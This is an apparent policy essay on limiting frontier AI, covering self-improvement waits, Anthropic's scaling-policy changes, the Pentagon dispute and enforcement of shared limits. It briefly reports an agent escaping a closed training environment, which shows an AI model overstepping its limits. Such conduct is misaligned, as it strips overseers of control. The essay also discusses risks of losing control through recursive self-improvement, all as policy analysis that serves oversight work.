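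Nobody could ask everyone in the world for permission, and if each person had a veto, governments would have to ban driving too. Pedestrians don't individually consent to traffic, but they have some say through the politicians who set speed limits, and most of them gain from having roads. Consent therefore seems to matter less for the exact number than for who chooses it. A government that answers to the people at risk has a better claim to decide than a company that profits from the model. That claim is still incomplete, because a national government doesn't answer to foreigners, who would face much of the same danger.

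### The cost of acting early

A wide margin means applying safeguards to models that are still harmless, which hinders useful work. If scores rise by 4 points a month, every extra 12 points of margin brings the restrictions forward by three months. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also paused some training for two weeks, and monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Defenders who can't use the best model may leave flaws unfixed, and attackers with access to another model could exploit them. Google decided against stricter security for models that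 reach its cyber threshold, partly because defenders can also use AI and society can adapt.

The main reply is that some mistakes can't be undone. A company can remove an unnecessary safeguard next month, but nobody can undo an epidemic or the theft of a model's files. One of OpenAI's criteria for the dangers it tracks most closely is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. If the two mistakes look about equally bad, it makes sense to risk the one that can be corrected as evidence comes in.

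But delay can do permanent harm too, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover. The risk of irreversible harm is a better argument for a short delay that will produce new information than for an open-ended one. The pause over Astra produced such information, but another year of laboratory trials on an outdated model might not.

The argument also depends on how a developer releases a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that biological and cyber misuse is a relatively low-stakes problem when a company runs the model on its own computers, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. Two cases of cyber misuse give this some support, since Anthropic's investigators uncovered both and neither was a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who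 used an AI agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025, and a Chinese state-sponsored group that later automated most of a spying campaign.

There may be no such warning before a biological disaster, since the first successful attack could be the disaster. A developer also can't withdraw a model once its files are public. Both are reasons for a wider margin than a company would need for the cyber abilities of a model it can switch off.

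## Limiting AI autonomy and self-improvement

The misuse thresholds limit how much a model may help a person do harm. Other proposals limit what AI may do with little or no human involvement, such as copying itself to new computers, choosing whom to kill or building its own successor. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Many researchers fear that people would soon be unable to understand or correct the resulting systems.

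### Why autonomy is harder to limit than capability

A tester can try to observe a model's abilities, but its autonomy also depends on how people use it. A company could check everything a model does one day and let it work unsupervised the next, and no test of the model would reveal the change.

Companies also delegate in small steps. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and most expected delegation to continue in roughly three stages. AI would first speed up human researchers, then handle parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally run whole research projects. This is the sorites problem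 again, because delegating any single task does not put AI in charge.

Many proposals require a human "in the loop", who may do little except approve what the AI does. If an AI system proposes 400 changes to a company's code in an eight-hour day, an engineer who has to approve each one has 72 seconds per change. If she approves nearly all of them, the approval record doesn't show whether the changes were good or she stopped reading them. An auditor could find out by planting 50 faulty changes and counting how many she rejects. The company also has a reason to give her less and less to do. A professor in the interview study predicted that once AI can run whole projects, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove people from the process.

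### The proposed red lines

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about extreme risks from AI. One of the red lines in their consensus statement, which Field and colleagues quote, is that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval".

This wording leaves open how much a single approval can cover. A manager might approve every training run separately, or approve a research programme in January and let AI run it for the rest of the year. The ban on copying is broader than it needs to be. Companies run many copies of a model at once, and an AI agent may start several more to divide up a task. The frightening case is a model that copies itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, and a red line limited to that case would be easier to defend.

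The best-known campaign for such limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people signed it, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They urged governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines, but its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

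Supporters generally want a red line to be clear enough that people can tell when someone has crossed it, to forbid something obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons does well on all three criteria. Almost nobody wants a machine to have that authority, and a government either grants it or doesn't, though outsiders would struggle to check whether it had.

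A ban on self-improvement does much worse. Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code for filtering data. Both help produce better models, and hardly anyone objects to either. Banning all self-improvement would therefore forbid ordinary engineering, and banning only the dangerous kind would require defining where it begins.

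With less than four weeks left before the campaign's deadline, governments have not reached the agreement it asked for. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But President Trump told the UN General Assembly that month that the United States would not support any "globalist scheme" of AI control (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). His deadline falls almost a year after the campaign's. The framework he described consists mainly of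 shared evaluation, incident reporting and oversight, all of which a government could accept without agreeing to forbid anything.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research, out of 182 they had invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from non-profits and other companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were divided over whether red lines were a good way to control it, but almost all favoured measures that would let outsiders see what companies were doing.

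The main difficulty, according to a forecaster at a non-profit, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a government could forbid companies to build any model that scores above 90 per cent on a set of AI research tasks. An inspector could check the score, but one model might score 95 because it is good at short exercises, while another that scores 85 could run a research programme for months. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the danger better, but nobody could say exactly when a company had broken it.

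Every proxy drifts to some degree from the danger it stands for, but AI regulators have nothing like the roadside data on drink-driving to show them how far a concrete limit has drifted. This is a strong objection to a ban based on one test score, but a much weaker one to using the score to trigger an inspection.

Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce red lines. One researcher at a frontier company said verifying companies' compliance would be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Others worried that a limit could be set too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. A former frontier researcher was more positive, describing a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This view is close to Schauer's case for rules as a way of allocating power.

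The study can't show how common any of these views is, because participants were not a random sample, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviewers also used an unusual definition of a red line, describing it as a limit whose crossing should "trigger a big response" from developers or governments. That could cover a trigger for action as well as a ban, so some opponents of red lines might have accepted a narrow prohibition, and some supporters might have rejected one.

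The question of timing has since become practical. By November 2026, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). METR found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). One frontier researcher in the interviews had predicted that companies might reach such a threshold and find it was "not that big of a deal". So far Anthropic has added precautions but has not halted its work. This is consistent with both the prediction and the early part of an acceleration that later becomes dangerous.

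### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would not require a definition of autonomy. He accepts that self-improvement ranges from mundane engineering to what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between them, he suggests requiring a company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

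Anthropic adopted a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and "a first small step", and said the period might get longer.

The proposal uses a count of days because it is hard to judge how much of the research AI is doing. Warnock's committee similarly chose a day count over a judgement about each embryo's development. Both limits are 14 days only by coincidence. British law allows research on an embryo until day 14 and forbids it afterwards, whereas Anthropic allows a use of its model only after a 14-day wait. A longer limit would therefore make the British rule looser but Anthropic's stricter.

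Amodei's reasons for waiting don't establish how long the wait should be. He compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The Straits Times reports his view that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, but a one-day wait would also do that. The newspaper attributes the gap between the 60 to 90 days he recommends and Anthropic's 14 days to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

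If the wait is meant to give people time to test the model, it should last as long as the tests take. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) made this case on LessWrong nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay appeared. It proposed a minimum of 10 days, which might rise to 90 because the problems of more capable models can take longer to appear, especially when many copies work together or a task lasts a long time.

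If the wait is meant to slow the cycle, its length should depend on how quickly new models arrive. Assuming every round of research needs the newest model, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic's rule would hardly restrict the number of rounds at a company that produces four major models a year, but it would matter much more if AI shortened each round to a few weeks.

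### What counts as use

Anthropic's rule has an important exception that lets staff use the new model for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and that its models found many of them. Keeping the best model away from that work for two weeks could leave flaws unfixed for longer.

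But the exception is hard to confine because some research serves both purposes. A technique that makes models follow instructions more faithfully makes them safer and more useful for the next round of research. An employee who wanted to start early could describe much of this work as safety research. The exception also gives a new model access to sensitive systems when people have had the least time to test it.

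The LessWrong proposal is stricter. It would let a company test the new model for safety but not use it internally for anything else, even security work. This rule would be easier to police, because an inspector would not have to judge the purpose of each research project. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named version of the model to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision.

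That proposal also addresses when the waiting period starts. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. If the wait begins only when training ends, a developer might use a nearly finished checkpoint in the meantime. Under the stricter rule, the developer would file a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with the auditor and could not use that checkpoint until the waiting period had passed. With a 14-day wait, a checkpoint filed on 10 March would become available on 24 March, and one filed on 20 March on 3 April. The developer could not swap in a later version unnoticed, because its fingerprint would be different. Training the same model further would not count as use.

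A company might also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly greater" capability. As with the misuse thresholds, the remedy is a baseline that doesn't move with every release. The LessWrong proposal compares each model with the last one that completed a wait, so small gains add up until they trigger a new wait. Someone still has to decide how large a gain counts as significant, which brings back the measurement problems that a day count was supposed to avoid.

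Outsiders also need a way to check whether staff obeyed the rule. A fingerprint shows when the timed period began, but only the company's internal records show who used the model and for what. Amodei proposes that evaluators work inside frontier companies with roughly the same access as employees, which is close to essential for checking compliance with a rule about internal use.

### How much time the wait would buy

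The mathematician Olle Häggström found Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a model that Anthropic could no longer stop. Even if all progress halted during each wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months.

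Progress would not halt, because researchers could go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast as the old one. In a 60-day wait, they do work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so they lose only 20 days. In general,

days lost = length of wait × (1 − old speed / new speed).

If the new model tripled their speed, they would lose 40 days. The wait therefore has very little effect when each new model is only slightly better than the last, and the most effect when a new model is much better, which is when a control rod is most useful.

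Two analyses estimated the total delay using a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers the arrival of superintelligence. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) covers when AI could fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work.

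| Outcome delayed | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, if all progress stops during six waits (Häggström's method) | 84 days | 360 days (60-day wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |

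The last three rows aren't independent evidence, since they come from the same underlying model, and Lifland stresses that his medians are very uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the longer wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027. Even so, the estimates suggest that Häggström's figure of 84 days was too high, which strengthens Häggström's complaint.

They also fall short of Amodei's own hopes. In a September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about two days. At that rate, delaying it by a year would require a wait of about six months, and probably longer, because the 14-day wait produced more delay per day than the 60-day one. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule, under which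 only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

Lifland still welcomes the waiting period, partly because it would give companies practice at slowing down. He thinks it would do more than another step Anthropic announced the same day, delaying the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. He estimates that if research continues during the delay, this would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

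Häggström's deeper objection doesn't depend on these numbers. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Someone who accepts this will reject a 90-day wait almost as firmly as a 14-day one, just as people who think embryo research is killing reject both 14-day and 28-day limits. Amodei disagrees with the premise because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He also thinks a general halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

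Given these estimates, someone who shares Amodei's view has reason to question Anthropic's choice of 14 days. According to Constantin, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that waits 60 days on its own loses less than 60 days of progress, so his view doesn't necessarily rule out a wait that long. If each new model is only slightly better for research than the last, waiting sets the company back little, and Anthropic could accept a longer period. If each is much better, waiting sets the company back more but also does more to prevent a runaway cycle, so a company can't consistently claim that the wait is an effective brake and that it barely slows its own progress.

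### Lines drawn on a role

Governments have taken a different approach to weapons, reserving certain decisions for people instead of setting a numerical limit. The Global Call's organisers say that the United States and China have already agreed not to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. A limit like this doesn't go out of date as models improve, because it doesn't depend on how capable they are. It is also conspicuous in the way Schelling thought the ban on poison gas was, since "no AI launches" leaves less to argue about than "only some AI launches".

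Commitments about other weapons are less definite. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes how ministers and UN officials called on states in September 2026 to open negotiations on a binding treaty at a conference in Geneva that November. On 21 November, the conference agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to write them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding.

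Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Human involvement does not guarantee human control, because an officer who approves one target a minute from a list drawn up by AI is involved in each decision but may control very little.

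Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked other countries to accept a broader principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He hopes to reach an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). This principle is a standard rather than a bright line, because somebody has to judge what counts as control. Burnham also wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. An inspector could test part of this by ordering a company to shut down a working AI agent and timing how long it takes.

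A rule that reserves decisions for people works best when the decisions are few and important. People cannot carefully review every line of code that AI writes, but a company starts only a handful of frontier training runs a year. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally. A government could also require that a named person read the assessment and have the authority to refuse, and that the company record the decision. AI could still do most of the research between these decisions, but a person would have a realistic chance to stop the next model before work on it began.

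## Keeping an AI limit in place against competitors and governments

A person with the authority to refuse a training run may find that authority hard to use if a rival is about to start one or a government wants the result. Anthropic's limits on itself have come under both kinds of pressure. In 2023 it committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and it withdrew the commitment in February 2026 without ever having had to pause. It also refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and has kept to that refusal even though the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain as a result.

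### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of AI capability to the safeguards each would need. The company described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund explain that this commitment implied a pause if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

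Anthropic's commitment always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

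Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the language about pausing. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for capability levels further ahead. It moved a security standard designed to stop even governments from stealing a model into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The company committed to maintaining its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do.

Anthropic has replaced the old commitment with a published list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The report needs outside review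 only if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the public version leaves out important evidence.

Anthropic's main reason was that other companies would carry on. It argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It also cited its difficulty in telling whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. Its last reason was that no company could provide some safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

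The last reason is weak by itself. A commitment to pause without safeguards matters most when the safeguards can't be built, so being unable to build them is a reason to pause. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to improve the tests, or to act before the answer is clear, as Anthropic did in 2025. Only the argument about competitors supports continuing without the safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

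### What critics and defenders made of it

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it with reservations. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Some people also lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the commitment was firmer than it was. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may treat the change as permission to weaken theirs without publishing anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

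They defend dropping the commitment by comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They prefer the third option to keeping a commitment that the company would not have followed.

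Candour has value, because a company that quietly stretches an exception makes its other commitments harder to believe. The old policy had also discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could have forced a pause. But the commitment had little protection, because Anthropic could change it itself. The chief executive and one other officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it may give no advance notice.

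### Why a limit kept by one company gives way

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each keep a safety limit or drop it. Each cell of this invented example lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B keeps the limit | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs for companies A and B illustrate Anthropic's argument. Both prefer a shared limit to none, because it gives them 3 each instead of 1. But if A keeps the limit whatever B does, B can get 4 by dropping it. That leaves A with 0, and it would get 1 if it dropped the limit too.

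Critics can dispute the payoff of 0 for pausing alone. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have spurred others to act. If that made pausing alone worth 2 to A, A should keep the limit even after B drops it, because dropping it too is worth only 1. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, since no leading company has tried a long pause. The table also counts only the companies' interests, and a pause that is bad for a company could still be good for the public.

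A shared limit is not safe either, because each company gains 1 by dropping it while the other keeps it. A penalty can remove the temptation if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the limit.

If every breach comes to light, a penalty larger than the gain from the breach is enough to deter it, but if only one in four does, the penalty must be more than four times the gain. A limit therefore needs both someone who can detect breaches and someone who can punish them.

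Company A can also keep the limit only while company B does, as in Myerson's example. B then gets a payoff of 3 if it keeps the limit and 1 if it drops it. A clause that makes one company's limit depend on its competitor's can therefore help maintain a shared limit, as long as each company can see what the other is doing.

### The clauses about competitors

Other developers have such clauses. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. The 2025 version of Google's framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

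| Framework | Starting point | What competitors' conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Strict | Anthropic may loosen its limits in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Strict | It may loosen them if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Strict | It may loosen them after confirming the facts and announcing the change, if this adds little risk and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival |
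| Google, 2025 | Recommendations for the industry | Google's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Existing safeguards only | It will do more if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk |

OpenAI's clause sets the most conditions for loosening safeguards. But OpenAI could stay "more protective" than a competitor with almost no safeguards while keeping very few of its own, so the least careful company could still lower the standard.

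Anthropic's 2026 clause works in the opposite direction. If the company has a clear lead, it will delay its most capable models until it can make a strong case that they are safe, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it can too. If a competitor only adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it but may not delay.

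The 2024 clause kept the strict limit in place unless Anthropic concluded that a competitor was careless, whereas the 2026 clause keeps a weaker limit in place unless there is strong evidence that every competitor is careful. With perfect information, both could lead to the same limit, but they differ when nobody is sure what competitors are doing, which is most of the time. A clear lead would also trigger a delay, but Anthropic will seldom have one, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

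In every row, the company that would benefit from a looser limit decides whether the condition has been met.

### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a limit on how people use a model. The company had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms, and the company refused on the 26th.

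According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, Hegseth responded quickly, declaring on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, officials ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, by 2 September.

Such a limit is hard for a supplier to police because asking whether a customer is respecting its terms can make the supplier look like a security threat. One of the department's reasons was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, but a senior official wrote that it raised the concern that the company might disable its software.

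Two courts reached different results because the government had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside one designation. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law.

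The majority in Washington held that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but said its motives did not matter, because the legal definition depends on a company's conduct. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges noted that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. They rejected the free speech claim because they thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

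Judge Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stands until it acts. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published that day, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, noting that it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

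Anthropic has also kept to its refusal. As a result, it lost the Pentagon's business and work for the department through contractors, though it still listed on the stock market in November. But the refusal limits only what Anthropic will supply. The Pentagon can buy from a company that accepts its terms, so the people Anthropic wanted to protect may be no safer. That would change only if other suppliers also refused or a law bound the Pentagon.

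The two limits probably fared differently because Anthropic stood to lose more by keeping one than the other. Refusing the Pentagon lost it one large customer, whereas a long pause could have put it behind every competitor. A refusal is also easier to recognise than a shortfall in safeguards. Still, Anthropic was penalised for keeping its limit, which gives its competitors a reason not to do the same.

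### Who could enforce a shared limit

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for shared, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They suggest perplexity, which OpenAI had already proposed and which measures how well a model predicts text, as the common measure.

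Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's post names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. Downes (2026), commenting on the post in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because a moving limit can still constrain a company if someone else decides when it moves. The post also gives a test for the first threshold, which is whether people can still monitor what the models do. But without an outside decision-maker, each company could apply that test to itself.

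OpenAI's conduct is better evidence of its seriousness. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, the company suspended training and testing of its strongest models. Constantin reports that OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies will evidently accept short delays on their own, but we can't tell from either case whether one would stop for a year.

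Outside evaluators could make breaches easier to detect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he wants evaluators embedded in every frontier company, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has begun to work with some embedded evaluators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them do, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If the AI industry pays them competitively, he argues, they depend on the companies they are checking. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron's collapse.

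Karpf is right that a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily. In the formula above, evaluators raise the chance of detection, but this does little good if the penalty is zero. Bad publicity might be a kind of penalty if the evaluators are free to publish. A levy on all frontier developers, collected and paid out by a regulator, would solve much of the salary problem.

The White House obtained a broader but looser promise on 29 September. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that calls for four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it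 only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord sets no limit on capability, so an auditor could report that a company's controls were failing but not that a model was too capable to build. Its main value is that six competitors have accepted the same description of good oversight, which a legislature could later turn into a requirement. The text mentions that possibility but doesn't commit anyone to it.

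A binding law would also apply to competitors, so a company that obeyed it would not be acting alone. Amodei wants one that covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the overall pace of AI. He also thinks a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A law could also help companies coordinate. Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

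Penalties have to be large enough to deter companies. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like OpenAI, reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. A regulator can also order a company to withdraw a model, which may hurt the company more than a fine. But the Pentagon dispute suggests that relying on government alone is risky, because the state that enforces a limit on companies may want to buy what the limit forbids.

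National laws also don't cover foreign competitors. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, but he acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may prevent a misunderstanding but doesn't limit either country's AI.

No court could punish either government for breaking a shared limit. As with poison gas, each would have to comply for fear that the other would otherwise stop complying, and this works only if each can detect the other's breaches. The first agreement should therefore limit something that leaves traces outside the laboratory, such as very large training runs. Such a limit would miss dangerous models trained with less computing power, but a more accurate measure of danger would be of little use if neither side could check it.

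| Remedy | Who can verify a breach? | Who can move the limit? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| Voluntary embedded evaluators | The evaluators, while they have access | The company | Bad publicity, if they can publish |
| White House accord | Internal staff and an outside auditor | Each company sets its own controls | Nothing in law |
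| Binding law | Auditors with a legal right of access | The legislature, or a regulator it appoints | Fines or withdrawal of the model |
| Agreement with China | Each government, for activity it can observe | Both by agreement, or either by leaving | The other side's restraint |

Binding law does best on all three questions, and evaluators would strengthen it by finding breaches to punish. But a legislature can't rewrite a technical limit every few months, so the law also needs a procedure for revising the limit.

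### A model clause for revising a limit

The following clause could go into a statute, a licence or an agreement between companies. The periods are illustrative.

1. **Grounds.** A developer may ask to loosen the limit only if new evidence shows that the danger begins at a higher level, if better safeguards have passed an independent test, or if a competitor has crossed the limit without equivalent safeguards. Cost, a customer's demand and a competitor's expected future conduct are not grounds.
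2. **Notice.** The developer must publish its request and evidence at least 90 days before any change. It may give secret evidence to the reviewer alone, but must say that it has done so.
3. **Decision.** A reviewer whom no developer appoints, pays or can dismiss decides the request and publishes reasons. If the ground is a competitor's breach, the reviewer must first consider whether someone can stop the competitor.
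4. **Default.** The old limit stays in force until the reviewer approves a new one. It also stays if the evidence is inconclusive or the reviewer misses the deadline.
5. **Emergencies.** The reviewer may tighten the limit immediately for up to 180 days, and may renew the restriction only on fresh evidence.
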